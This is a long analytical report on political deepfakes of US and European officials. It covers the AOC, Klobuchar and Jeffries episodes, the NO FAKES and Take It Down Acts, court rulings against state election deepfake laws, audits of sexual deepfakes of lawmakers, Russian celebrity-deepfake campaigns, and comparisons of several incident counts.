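In the summer of 2025 the clothing company American Eagle ran a campaign with the actress Sydney Sweeney that played on the words "jeans" and "genes". Some critics took it as praise for white ancestry. An Instagram account called MemeRunnerGPT then posted an AI video of Ocasio-Cortez denouncing the campaign on the floor of Congress. In the video she calls the adverts "blatant Nazi propaganda" and talks about Sweeney's "bouncy little fun bags", according to TV Insider's *NewsNation's Chris Cuomo Roasted After Falling for AOC-Sydney Sweeney Deepfake*.

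On 6 August Chris Cuomo, an anchor on the cable channel NewsNation, shared the video as if it were real. He complained that Ocasio-Cortez had said "nothing about Hamas" but had found time to talk about a jeans advert (Salon, 2025). She replied, "This is a deepfake dude. Please use your critical thinking skills," and accused him of reposting Facebook memes and calling it journalism (Goddard, 2025).

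Cuomo deleted the post but still demanded that she disavow the words in the video, Pfefferkorn writes in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*. Cuomo apologized on air that evening, though grudgingly, according to The Daily Beast's *Chris Cuomo Gives AOC Bizarre Non-Apology After Falling for Sydney Sweeney Deepfake*.

The video had a "parody" watermark, which was still there when Cuomo shared it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1170* describes the clip as prominently labelled. But Cuomo's followers received it from a news anchor who was arguing with it in earnest, rather than from an account with "Meme" in its name. The database attributes the harm mainly to his repost and notes that nobody has confirmed who made the clip.

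Cuomo wasn't the only prominent person to make this kind of mistake that summer. Pfefferkorn recalls that two weeks earlier Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, had posted a fake resignation letter from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Lee deleted it and said he didn't know whether it was legitimate.

### Klobuchar and the same advert

The fake video of Klobuchar used real footage of her at a Senate hearing on 30 July. Someone dubbed it with a clone of her voice demanding that Democrats get adverts with attractive women too, and saying that "we're the party of ugly people". Lead Stories (2025) compared the clip with the hearing and found that she had said none of this. News coverage doesn't identify who made the video.

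Klobuchar came across the clip on X, where it had over a million views. She described the experience in a New York Times article on 20 August, which the Minnesota Star Tribune republished as Klobuchar (2025), *What I didn't say about Sydney Sweeney*. She had trouble getting the video taken down, according to CBS News' *Sen. Klobuchar warns of AI's dangers after Sydney Sweeney "deepfake" video surfaces*. She wrote of "sinking hours of time and resources" into limiting the spread of one clip.

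Her article also prompted new stories about the fake three weeks after the hearing, including some by writers who thought she was wrong to complain. Some of these stories may have become duplicate entries.

### A sombrero and a government shutdown

On Monday 29 September Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, met Trump at the White House to discuss government funding, which was due to run out the next night. Hours later Trump posted a video of the two men set to mariachi music. Schumer, in a fake voice, says "Nobody likes Democrats", while Jeffries stands silently beside him with a sombrero and a handlebar moustache. Trump posted the video on X and on Truth Social, where users reshared it 19,400 times, according to PolitiFact. Straight Arrow News' *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats* reports 23 million views. As with many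 of Trump's AI posts, it isn't clear who made the video.

Jeffries called the video "racist and fake" and told Trump to "say it to my face" next time, TheWrap's *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's 'Racist and Fake' AI Clip* reports. Trump responded with another video, which showed Jeffries saying that bigotry would get Trump nowhere, before a sombrero and moustache appeared on Jeffries, according to Dobkin's *Trump posts another vulgar and racist AI video mocking Jeffries* (2025).

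Madeleine Dean, a Democratic representative from Pennsylvania, confronted House Speaker Mike Johnson about the first video. "It's bigoted. It's racist. You should call it out," she told him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A Republican senator called the video hilarious.

Schumer is the one who appears to say something he never said, but Jeffries got most of the attention. Of the two, only Jeffries is among the six officials with the most incidents in the Cybernews count. Resemble AI may have labelled the episode with Jeffries's name because it was in the headlines, since people were arguing about the sombrero.

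### Intent, effect and correction

The Ocasio-Cortez video has a watermark, so its maker probably didn't mean to deceive anyone. The maker of the Jeffries video probably didn't either, since the sombrero is plainly a costume and no party leader would say what Schumer says in it. The Klobuchar clip is harder to judge. Its wording is absurd, but it uses footage of a real hearing, and a copy on YouTube had a caption that began "BREAKING!!!" and presented her remarks as news. Its maker may have been joking, while the person who uploaded that copy may have wanted people to believe it. An incident database with one entry for the clip can't easily record both intentions.

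The best evidence of deception is for the Ocasio-Cortez video, the one with a clear label. Cuomo, a professional journalist, took it seriously in public. Lead Stories checked the Klobuchar clip, which suggests that some people were unsure about it, but the coverage doesn't name anyone who was fooled. It seems unlikely that anyone thought Jeffries had gone to the White House in a sombrero. He objected mainly to the racism, which a "made with AI" label would not have addressed.

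The three politicians also differed in how easily they could get a correction. Ocasio-Cortez had only to persuade one anchor, who could then reach much of the audience he had misled. Klobuchar could deny saying the words in the New York Times, but she couldn't take the clip off X. Most people faked this way would have neither that platform nor a staff to contact social media companies. Jeffries, who leads his party in the House, could do the least, because the person best placed to withdraw the video was Trump, who had posted it. Ars Technica's *The AI slop drops right from the top* (2025) argues that senior elected officials have "a special duty to model truth-seeking behavior", but no law obliged Trump to take the video down.

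### The NO FAKES Act

In her article, Klobuchar called on Congress to pass new laws to protect people whose voice or likeness is copied with AI without their permission. She argued, in effect, that she had very few options even though a senator can at least make a denial heard.

The main bill on the subject is the NO FAKES Act, short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. Its sponsors introduced it in April 2025 and a revised version on 20 May 2026. Klobuchar and Dean are among the sponsors of the revised bill, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, leads the Senate effort with Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware.

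The bill would give everyone a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that people and companies that produced or distributed a replica without permission would be liable. Platforms would have to remove unauthorized deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

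The duty on platforms would matter more to someone in Klobuchar's position than the right to sue the maker. A lawsuit would be difficult because nobody had identified the maker, but she could still send a demand to X.

Her critics think this is the problem. Techdirt (2025), a technology blog, called the clip "very stupid satire" that the First Amendment clearly protects. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mocked her for treating a joke about jeans as an emergency. Satirists have long made politicians say ridiculous things. A platform that could be liable for leaving a clip up would have a reason to remove it whenever a politician complained, without checking carefully whether it was satire.

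A reasonable answer is that a cartoon or an impression doesn't sound exactly like the senator. Viewers have to recognize an impression to enjoy it, whereas a voice clone can seem like a joke to one viewer and evidence to another. But this leaves open who should decide which clips are jokes, and the bill's supporters have not persuaded all their colleagues on that point.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Three Republicans, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, still raised free speech concerns, according to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, an account of the meeting by the consultancy Cogent Strategies. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Cruz objected.

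Cruz said the bill wasn't ready. He worried that it might cover AI pictures and videos like those Trump regularly shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He also worried about satire like The Onion's. A law based on permission should allow the pictures Trump posts of himself, since he can give that permission. The video of Jeffries and Schumer fits Cruz's concern much better, because neither man agreed to it.

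Blackburn replied that the NO FAKES Act was no threat to free speech and would help against online scams. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn, but the act, like the AI fraud bill, will lapse in early January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then.

### State election laws and the satire defence

Klobuchar has also sponsored a federal bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, that would ban deceptive AI-generated media about candidates for federal office. Several states have already passed laws with a similar aim, but courts have decided against most of those they have ruled on.

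| State law | What it required | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2655 | Large platforms had to block deceptive fakes of candidates | Struck down in August 2025 |
| California, AB 2839 | Nobody could distribute deceptive election media; satire needed a disclaimer | Struck down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Nobody could recklessly distribute deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Struck down in January 2026 |
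| Montana | Negative political ads with AI content needed a disclaimer | Ruled likely unconstitutional in September 2026 |
| Minnesota | A law on election deepfakes, which X Corp. is challenging | Undecided in September 2026 |

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave the fullest reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Christopher Kohls, who had made a fake campaign ad in Kamala Harris's voice, sued California over AB 2839. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and another humorist also sued.

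Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the toughest test in free speech law, because AB 2839 restricted speech according to its content. A law passes this test only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest because political deepfakes can mislead voters, and he cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. But he found that the law wasn't the least restrictive means, because California already had laws against defamation and invasion of privacy and hadn't shown that fact-checking and similar responses were inadequate. AB 2839 also allowed anyone who received a banned clip to sue over it, even if it hadn't harmed them.

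California argued that the law did not restrict satire, since it covered only media that a reasonable person would take for authentic. Mendez rejected this partly because the state had told the court earlier in the case that a voter could have believed Kohls's parody of Harris was real. A good voice clone makes a parody sound authentic, so a ban on authentic-sounding fakes will cover many parodies.

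The law did permit satire with a disclaimer, but Mendez found that the required text would fill the whole screen in many cases. "Put simply, a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," he wrote. The Ocasio-Cortez video is slight evidence that this isn't always true, since it had a watermark and still spread as a joke. However, its maker chose that watermark, which was presumably much smaller than the notice California required. The video also weakens the case for mandatory disclaimers, because the watermark didn't stop Cuomo from believing it was real.

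Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii reached a similar result in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 30 January, three days before Act 191 was due to take effect for the election year. The law made a first offence a petty misdemeanor. Dawn O'Brien, one of the plaintiffs, hoped to turn voters against Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green, by posting an AI picture of Trump endorsing him.

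Park noticed that such a law would be biased in practice. It covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, but "nobody will sue" over a fake that wins them votes. Flattering fakes, which make up a large part of the Purdue researchers' sample, would therefore go unpunished. California's law was more openly one-sided, because it prohibited only fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election.

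In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the Hawaii ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law. On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, supported California in court with a brief from Harvard's law clinic (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case*, 2025). It compared AB 2839 to existing laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but Mendez noted that the group had conceded the new law "sweeps more broadly".

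AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. California appealed, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026. Section 230 wouldn't block a federal bill in the same way, because Congress can write exceptions to its own law.

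Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters sided in September 2026 with a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law. The same month, Minnesota's attorney general asked a judge to dismiss X Corp.'s challenge to that state's deepfake law. He argued that the company hadn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. That argument concerns who may sue, so the state could win without a ruling on whether its law is constitutional.

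These decisions leave room for some laws on election deepfakes. Mendez suggested that California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allow lawsuits only by candidates who had actually been harmed by unprotected false speech. A law that narrow would not have helped Ocasio-Cortez, Klobuchar or Jeffries. Even the broader Hawaii law would not have covered any of the three videos, because it applied only from February to the general election in even-numbered years.

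### Do forgers prefer Democrats?

Excluding Trump, the Cybernews count has 66 incidents, and 37 of them (56%) involve Democrats. Ocasio-Cortez, Klobuchar and Jeffries together account for 20 of the 37. Duplicate entries about a jeans advert and a budget dispute could explain much of the Democratic total.

Ocasio-Cortez is the clearest case, with seven incidents in one quarter of 2025. There are no quarterly figures for Klobuchar or Jeffries, so treating each politician's incidents as a single episode is an extreme assumption, and certainly too extreme if Trump's two sombrero videos count separately. A fair comparison should also merge Rubio's ten incidents from the same quarter as Ocasio-Cortez's, since they may all be about the voicemails.

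| Incidents merged into one episode per person | Democrats | Republicans without Trump | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 29 | 56% |
| Ocasio-Cortez's seven | 31 | 29 | 52% |
| Ocasio-Cortez's seven and Rubio's ten | 31 | 20 | 61% |
| Ocasio-Cortez's seven, Klobuchar's six, Jeffries's five | 22 | 29 | 43% |
| All of these | 22 | 20 | 52% |

The Democratic share ranges from 43% to 61%, depending on whose incidents are merged, so the 56% is weak evidence that forgers who don't target Trump prefer to target Democrats.

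The difference between the parties is clearer among less famous officials. Outside the six people with the most incidents, Democrats have 17 and Republicans have four. Duplicates can't explain most of this gap, because the 17 incidents involve at least 13 different Democrats. Counting only one incident for each would still leave at least 13, more than three times the Republican number. One possible reason is that Trump often posts fakes of his opponents, while no Democrat with a comparable following is known to do the same to ordinary Republican members of Congress.

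## Fakes the count misses: sexual images of lawmakers and celebrity videos in the midterms

The videos of Ocasio-Cortez, Klobuchar and Jeffries became news because people argued about them in public. Sexual deepfakes made without the consent of the people they show seldom reach the news this way, since those people have good reasons not to draw attention to them. *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, an article by Shultz on the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) website, cites an estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those show women. Sexual images of adults make up only 12% of the incidents in Resemble AI's database. The 98% figure covers videos online and the 12% figure covers incidents in the news, so they aren't directly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that a count based on news stories misses most fakes of this kind.

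### A search for members of Congress

In November 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, searched deepfake pornography sites for members of Congress. Its researchers found the sites by typing phrases such as "deepfake porn" and "deepfake congress" into Google, according to USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024). They chose 11 sites, built a search engine that covered only those, and entered each member's name, including abbreviations and nicknames. They recorded the number of hits, which they called mentions, for each member.

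In December, the group reported finding 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. That is nearly one in six of the women in Congress and one in 386 of the men, according to the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* reports that younger members were more likely to appear, but party and home state made no difference.

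The group also said that women were 70 times more likely than men to appear on the sites. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a little over 60. The published number is probably a ratio of odds (the number of people in each group who appear divided by the number who don't), which comes to about 73.

The 35,239 hits are pages with a member's name on them, not separate fakes, and one video could appear on several pages. The group's press release calls the hits both "mentions" and "instances", and its subtitle refers to "tens of thousands of pieces" of abuse. The researchers didn't record the context of each hit, and they acknowledged that a common name could inflate the count. Putting names in quotation marks excluded many irrelevant pages, but not pages about somebody else with the same name. The figure of 26 members is more reliable than the number of mentions, because a member needs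 only one genuine hit to belong on the list.

The group told the members' offices what it had found. Within 48 hours, content showing 14 of the 26 had disappeared, but search results for at least nine members remained. The researchers couldn't explain the removals and said they might be a coincidence. They added that women without the resources of a member of Congress would be very unlikely to get such a quick response.

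In Britain, a 2024 Channel 4 investigation also found more than 30 women politicians on a single deepfake pornography site, including Angela Rayner, a senior Labour politician, according to The Star's *'Form of violence': Deepfake porn is being used to target women politicians* (2025).

### Why the 26 are mostly invisible to Cybernews

Cybernews found incidents for 23 of its 602 officials. If the reconstruction of the 602 posts is right, at most 18 of the 23 were members of Congress. The American Sunlight Project found fakes of 26 members on 11 websites at a single point in time, looking for only one kind of fake. The comparison is rough because the project searched for members of the Congress that ended in January 2025, while Cybernews started from officials in office in April 2026. But most members served in both Congresses, so turnover doesn't explain why the project found more.

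Nobody outside the project can check how far the two lists overlap, because the project withheld the members' names to avoid encouraging people to search for the images. Withholding the names also keeps these fakes out of any ranking of named officials, even though the study made national news. The AI Incident Database, which stores a copy of the USA Today article, treats the whole study as one incident. If Resemble AI did the same, its entry would cover 26 lawmakers without adding to any lawmaker's total.

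Some victims may not know that the fakes exist. In 2023, Nina Jankowicz, the project's chief executive and an author of the study, learned of sexual deepfakes of herself from a Google Alert, an automatic email about new search results. A search of the sites can find an image that neither the victim nor a journalist has noticed.

Site searches find only what is online at the time, while news databases keep their entries after a fake is gone. If the researchers had repeated their search two days after contacting the offices, they might have found content showing only 12 members.

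### The audit of European parliaments

Shultz (2026), the project's lead researcher, describes a much larger search in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a policy brief with the same title as the EDMO article. Between 16 and 20 July 2026, Shultz checked the names of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries against 160 web domains. Some of the domains host deepfake pornography, and others host "celebrity leaks" or secretly taken photographs of women. The audit left out upper houses, as well as independents and a few other groups too small to analyse.

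It found 138 women, from 22 countries, and nine men. The brief gives the rates as one in 14 women and one in 500 men, though its totals imply about one in 440 men. After adjusting for age, political leaning, prominence and several other factors, Shultz calculated that the odds of exposure were 33 times higher for women.

The audit uses "exposure" to cover more than fakes on display. Shultz sorted the hits into six categories, only some of which involve a site hosting a sexual deepfake. Others are "gateways", pages that put a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a "nudify" app. These apps turn a normal picture into a fake nude within seconds, and many don't work on pictures of men. Other hits are leftover records in Google's index. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover records that no longer led to a page anyone could find, so the difference between women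 and men is even larger for fakes that people can see.

Shultz tested the method with 100 invented names. Seven matched the names of real adult performers, and the rest produced no hits. If politicians' names matched performers' names equally often, the 5,872 would include about 400 such coincidences, far more than the 147 people on the final list. Shultz must therefore have excluded most of them, but a few mistaken matches could remain.

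The searches found fakes of one in six American congresswomen and one in 14 European women, but this difference doesn't show that the Americans are in more danger. The two searches took place 20 months apart and covered different sites, and several large sites, including MrDeepFakes, closed in between. Shultz thinks much of the activity has moved to less visible places.

In the audit, women who had served as cabinet ministers or party leaders were targeted considerably more than other women in parliament. Press coverage can't have directly produced this result, because Shultz searched the sites rather than the news. Fame therefore seems to attract this kind of fake too, but almost entirely when the famous person is a woman.

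### Do national laws reduce exposure?

According to Shultz's policy brief, parliamentarians in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes were no less exposed than those elsewhere. Shultz's EDMO article, which used different data, had reported that parliamentarians in countries with such laws were "meaningfully less likely to appear."

| | EDMO article | Policy brief |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarians | About 2,200 | 5,872 |
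| Countries | Eight democracies | 27 EU members |
| Domains searched | About two dozen | 160 |
| Strongest predictor of exposure | Gender | Gender |
| Effect of seniority or high office | Little | Higher exposure for women |
| Exposure where deepfake laws exist | Lower | No lower |

The EDMO article was online by 6 July, before the audit's searches began, so it can't be an early account of the same results. It calls its findings preliminary.

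The audit deserves more weight because it covers more countries and more sites. National laws vary by country, so the EDMO analysis had only eight cases for comparing them, however many politicians it included. One or two countries with unusually low exposure could have produced the whole effect. But the audit counts leftover search records and links to apps, and a law against publishing fake images might reduce the number of images without affecting either.

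Neither study can show whether laws work. A country may pass a law because its politicians have already suffered badly, which would make the law look useless, and many of the sites may operate from abroad. The policy brief attributes its result to a failure of enforcement, not policy. That may be right, but badly designed laws would produce the same result.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

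When the American Sunlight Project published its study, the US had no federal law that punished people for making and spreading sexual deepfakes of adults. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

The act gave platforms another year to prepare for their own duties, which apply broadly to websites and apps where users post content. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to request the removal of such images. They must take down an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the act. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to *Nonconsensual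 Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

The FTC began enforcement with letters on 11 May reminding major platforms of their obligations, the National Law Review reports. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making one. The agency intends to enforce the rules "vigorously", according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The FTC's guidance, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), says the agency is monitoring compliance and investigating violations. It also suggests that platforms number each request so that victims can track it.

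The FTC also recommends hashing, in which a platform computes a short code from an image it has removed and checks new uploads against that code. This helps because people often repost the same image. The duty to remove "identical" copies may not cover cropped or otherwise altered versions, though some kinds of hashing can recognize those too.

The 48-hour limit applies only after someone makes a request, so it would help a congresswoman who knows about a fake and can find it on a platform that obeys the law. Shultz criticizes the US act and similar laws in France and Australia because they take effect only after somebody has made an image, and usually after it has spread. They also don't stop people from making fakes with software on their own computers.

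There are also too many sexualized deepfakes to remove one request at a time. Shultz cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that the chatbot Grok generated three million of them in January 2026.

Closing entire sites can help more people at once. Shortly before the policy brief came out, the Manhattan district attorney's office seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 of the parliamentarians in the audit. But Shultz found that 47 records from another seized domain still appeared in Google searches more than a month after its seizure.

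### Hollywood actors against the Democrats

Sexual deepfakes of lawmakers use the lawmakers' own likenesses, but a September 2026 campaign against Democratic candidates for Congress used the likenesses of actors. Cybernews had finished its count by then, but the campaign is a useful test of what its method would pick up.

On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts appeared on X, each with two short videos. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes the 16 clips, in which Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd and other actors seem to tell people not to vote for Democrats. In most, the actor claims to have learned something so disturbing about the party that they can no longer vote for it, then asks viewers to share the video. The false accusations include corruption and child abuse. Some clips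 attack a particular candidate, such as Roy Cooper, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina.

According to *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026), the makers took genuine footage of the actors, altered the audio and added CNN's logo. Forgers used the same simple method for many of the fakes of Trump and Vance. The clips showed familiar faces, and the logo made them look like news.

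### Who was behind the videos, and who saw them

Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the videos to a Russian network it calls Matryoshka. The network runs large numbers of fake profiles and publishes the same material on several platforms at once, often under the logos of Western news organizations. The project identified the accounts that posted the videos as part of the network and gave The Insider links to the original posts.

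The headline of Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) goes further and says that US intelligence blames Russia, but the article is less specific. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, had told Politico about a classified report on Russian interference in the midterms. Meduza's account of that report doesn't mention the actors, and its information about the videos comes from researchers who track the bots. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) also attributes manipulated celebrity videos to Russian operatives, based on interviews with researchers and lawmakers who had received intelligence briefings. Russia is therefore likely responsible, though the public evidence comes mainly from the accounts' behaviour.

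It's hard to say how many people watched. Posts by Russian bots on X show tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reports that fake engagement inflates the numbers. A clip can reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Real viewers don't behave like that, so the audience on X was probably small.

None of these accounts offers evidence that the videos changed anyone's vote, but persuasion may not have been the main purpose. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Jackson interviews two Clemson University researchers who followed false stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Their study measured how well Russian propaganda changes what people talk about. It covered a different network, so it isn't direct evidence about the actors,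 but by its standard a clip that few people see on X can still succeed if journalists write about it. The news agency APA explained AI-manipulated celebrity videos about the midterms to readers in Austria in *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms* (2026).

Storm-1516, the network in the Clemson study, was probably also responsible for a separate set of videos in October. One shows a supposed former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, speaking to the camera, and falsely accuses Talarico of sexual assault. A post with the video had more than 1.3 million views, according to Meduza. Another video imitates a newscast and uses pictures of people who once worked for Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio.

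MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson linked these videos to Storm-1516 because the accounts that shared them had shared its earlier material. Hany Farid, now at Dartmouth College, judged that both videos were probably made or altered with AI, but called the one about Brown "fairly low-tech". X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still online a week before the election, some with hundreds of shares.

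### Whose face, and whose harm

A repeat of the Cybernews count would probably miss all these midterm videos. The actors hold no public office. Cooper, Brown and Talarico were candidates for the Senate, but none of them held one of the 602 posts in April 2026, so searching for their names would add nothing to the count either.

| Fake | Whose likeness the maker used | Who was most clearly harmed | Would it count for a serving official? |
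|---|---|---|---|
| Trump as pope | Trump | Nobody, though some Catholics took offence | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes of lawmakers | Mostly congresswomen | The same women | Only if a news story named them |
| Actors attacking Democrats | Julia Roberts and others | The candidates, the actors and any voters who believed it | No |
| Accusation against Talarico | A supposed former student | Talarico | No |
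| Fake newscast about Brown | Brown's former staff | Brown and the former staff | No |

The officials with the most incidents in the count are not necessarily those whom fakes harm most. Trump has 90 incidents in the Cybernews count, including pictures he chose to publish. The 26 members of Congress on the pornography sites averaged more than 1,300 mentions each, and some of them may have no incidents in the count. The harm also extends beyond the person in the picture. Susanna Gibson, a Democrat who narrowly lost a race for the Virginia legislature after an opponent's ally spread sexual recordings of her, told The 19th that young women had since said they were afraid to run for office. Her recordings were genuine, but a convincing fake could frighten people in the same way.

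The newscast about Brown also harmed Haya Akbik, who had been an intern for Brown several years earlier, by attributing false claims to her. "It's my name, it's my reputation," she told the Associated Press.

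## Other counts of who is deepfaked

The Cybernews ranking excludes candidates who hold no office, but other researchers have counted deepfakes of them too. The most careful count comes from a team at Northwestern University. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 231 deepfakes that appeared on social media around the 2024 presidential election. V.S. Subrahmanian, a member of the team, also tested the supposed recording of Vance criticizing Musk.

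### From 414 items to 231 fakes

The team drew on the Purdue University collection of political deepfakes, fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and Snopes (it put the AI Incident Database in this group), and news articles and blog posts found through Google Alerts for the word "deepfake".

These sources produced 414 items. The researchers removed 106 from outside May to December 2024, 59 that were no longer online, 16 from ordinary websites and two from platforms with too few examples. People probably delete harmful fakes more often than harmless ones, so removing the 59 may have made the sample milder than what voters saw.

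The researchers counted a fake once even if it appeared on several platforms, and listed every place they knew it had appeared. This rule is clearer than any Resemble AI has published. But they counted a video with a fake soundtrack twice, as a video and as an audio clip. Their total of 231 consists of 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips, so if every audio clip came from one of the videos, there would be only 207 separate fakes.

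Trump appears in 111 of the 231 fakes (48.1%), Kamala Harris in 79 (34.2%), Elon Musk in 38 (16.5%) and Joe Biden in 20 (8.7%). Barack Obama comes next with seven. The researchers counted everyone shown in each fake, so they did not have to decide whether Trump or Obama was the target of a video like the one of Obama's arrest.

Of the 231 fakes, 119 (51.5%) show only Republicans, 82 (35.5%) show only Democrats, and 30 show both. The researchers call the people shown "targeted", but their published totals don't separate flattering fakes from hostile ones. The Purdue researchers classified 70 fakes from one of the same sources and found that just over half were flattering.

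### One week in August

Of the 231 fakes, 149 (65%) appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August 2024, including 50 on 18 August. On most days in the eight months, none appeared.

The researchers tested whether fakes cluster around 21 "key election events", such as debates, conventions and rallies. Of the days within a week of a fake, 70% were also within a week of an event, compared with 21% of other days. The link was strongest for fakes published three or four days before an event. Postiglione and colleagues conclude that forgers tend to anticipate events more than react to them, but they admit the pattern is weak. The highest correlation was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers found no increase before the debates in September and October.

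A single week could explain most of this result. The researchers date the start of the Democratic convention to 21 August and Harris's acceptance of the nomination to 22 August, three and four days after the peak on 18 August. But the convention actually opened on 19 August, so the peak came one day before it, not three.

A new image generator, rather than the convention, may have caused the peak. On 13 August, Musk's company xAI gave paying users of X a generator that put few limits on pictures of politicians, and the burst of fakes began the next day. Most of the dataset consists of images, and Musk is the third most common subject, as one would expect if people were trying out his new tool. The researchers list public attention, deliberate campaigns, platform algorithms and coincidence as possible explanations for the spikes, but do not mention a new generator. Whatever the cause, the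 shares for Trump and Harris come mostly from one unusual week.

The findings on engagement are weaker still. Fakes published in the week before an event averaged 34,193 likes, compared with 16,740 for the rest. The researchers also compared shares, comments, saves and views, but only the difference in likes was statistically significant. By contrast, fakes from the week up to 21 August, when most of them appeared, averaged fewer likes than those from other times (22,809 compared with 60,978). A few very popular posts can greatly change such averages. Average views peaked at 79.9 million on 21 July, the day Biden left the race.

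### Trump's lead with his rivals included

Trump comes first in both the Northwestern and Cybernews counts, but his lead is much larger in the Cybernews count. He appears in 1.4 times as many fakes as Harris in the Northwestern data, while Cybernews found seven times as many incidents for him as for Rubio.

The "currently serving" rule can account for this difference. Of the ten people who appear most often in the Northwestern data, only Trump held one of Cybernews's 602 posts in April 2026. The three people tied for eighth place appear in four fakes each, so nobody outside the top ten can have more than four. Under the rule, Trump would still have 111 fakes, but the runner-up would have at most four instead of 79.

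Trump also came first in a count based partly on the source Cybernews used. In April 2025, Surfshark combined Resemble AI's database with the AI Incident Database and counted incidents involving politicians since 2017. Surfshark's *Deepfake statistics in early 2025* (2025) lists 25 incidents for Trump, 20 for Biden, six for Harris and four for Volodymyr Zelensky. With Biden included in the ranking, Trump led by only five incidents.

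That count also helps estimate how many of Trump's 90 incidents in the Cybernews study date from the 2024 campaign, a figure the press accounts leave out. If the two databases together held only 25 incidents for him by the end of March 2025, most of the 90 probably reached the news after that. But Resemble AI may have added older cases later, or Surfshark may have merged entries that Cybernews counted separately.

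The Northwestern team also found more fakes of Trump in eight months than Cybernews found incidents in two years, even though the two years include those eight months. Journalists wrote about the August flood of pictures as a whole, and few of the pictures would have had their own story, so a database built from news stories could have recorded dozens of them as one incident.

Including people out of office also narrows the gap between the parties. Republicans appear in 149 of the Northwestern fakes (65%) and Democrats in 112 (48%); 30 fakes include both. In the Cybernews count, the split was 76% to 24%.

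### Counts by four companies

In 2024 Kapwing, which runs an online video editor, counted requests for deepfakes of famous people. Quartz reports that its staff took a list of about 500 names and recorded by hand how many requests mentioned each one on the Discord channel of Pika, an AI video generator. Trump came first with 12,384 requests. The next three were Musk with 9,544, Taylor Swift with 8,202 and Biden with 7,956, according to A Journal of Musical Things' *Which artists have been deepfaked the most*.

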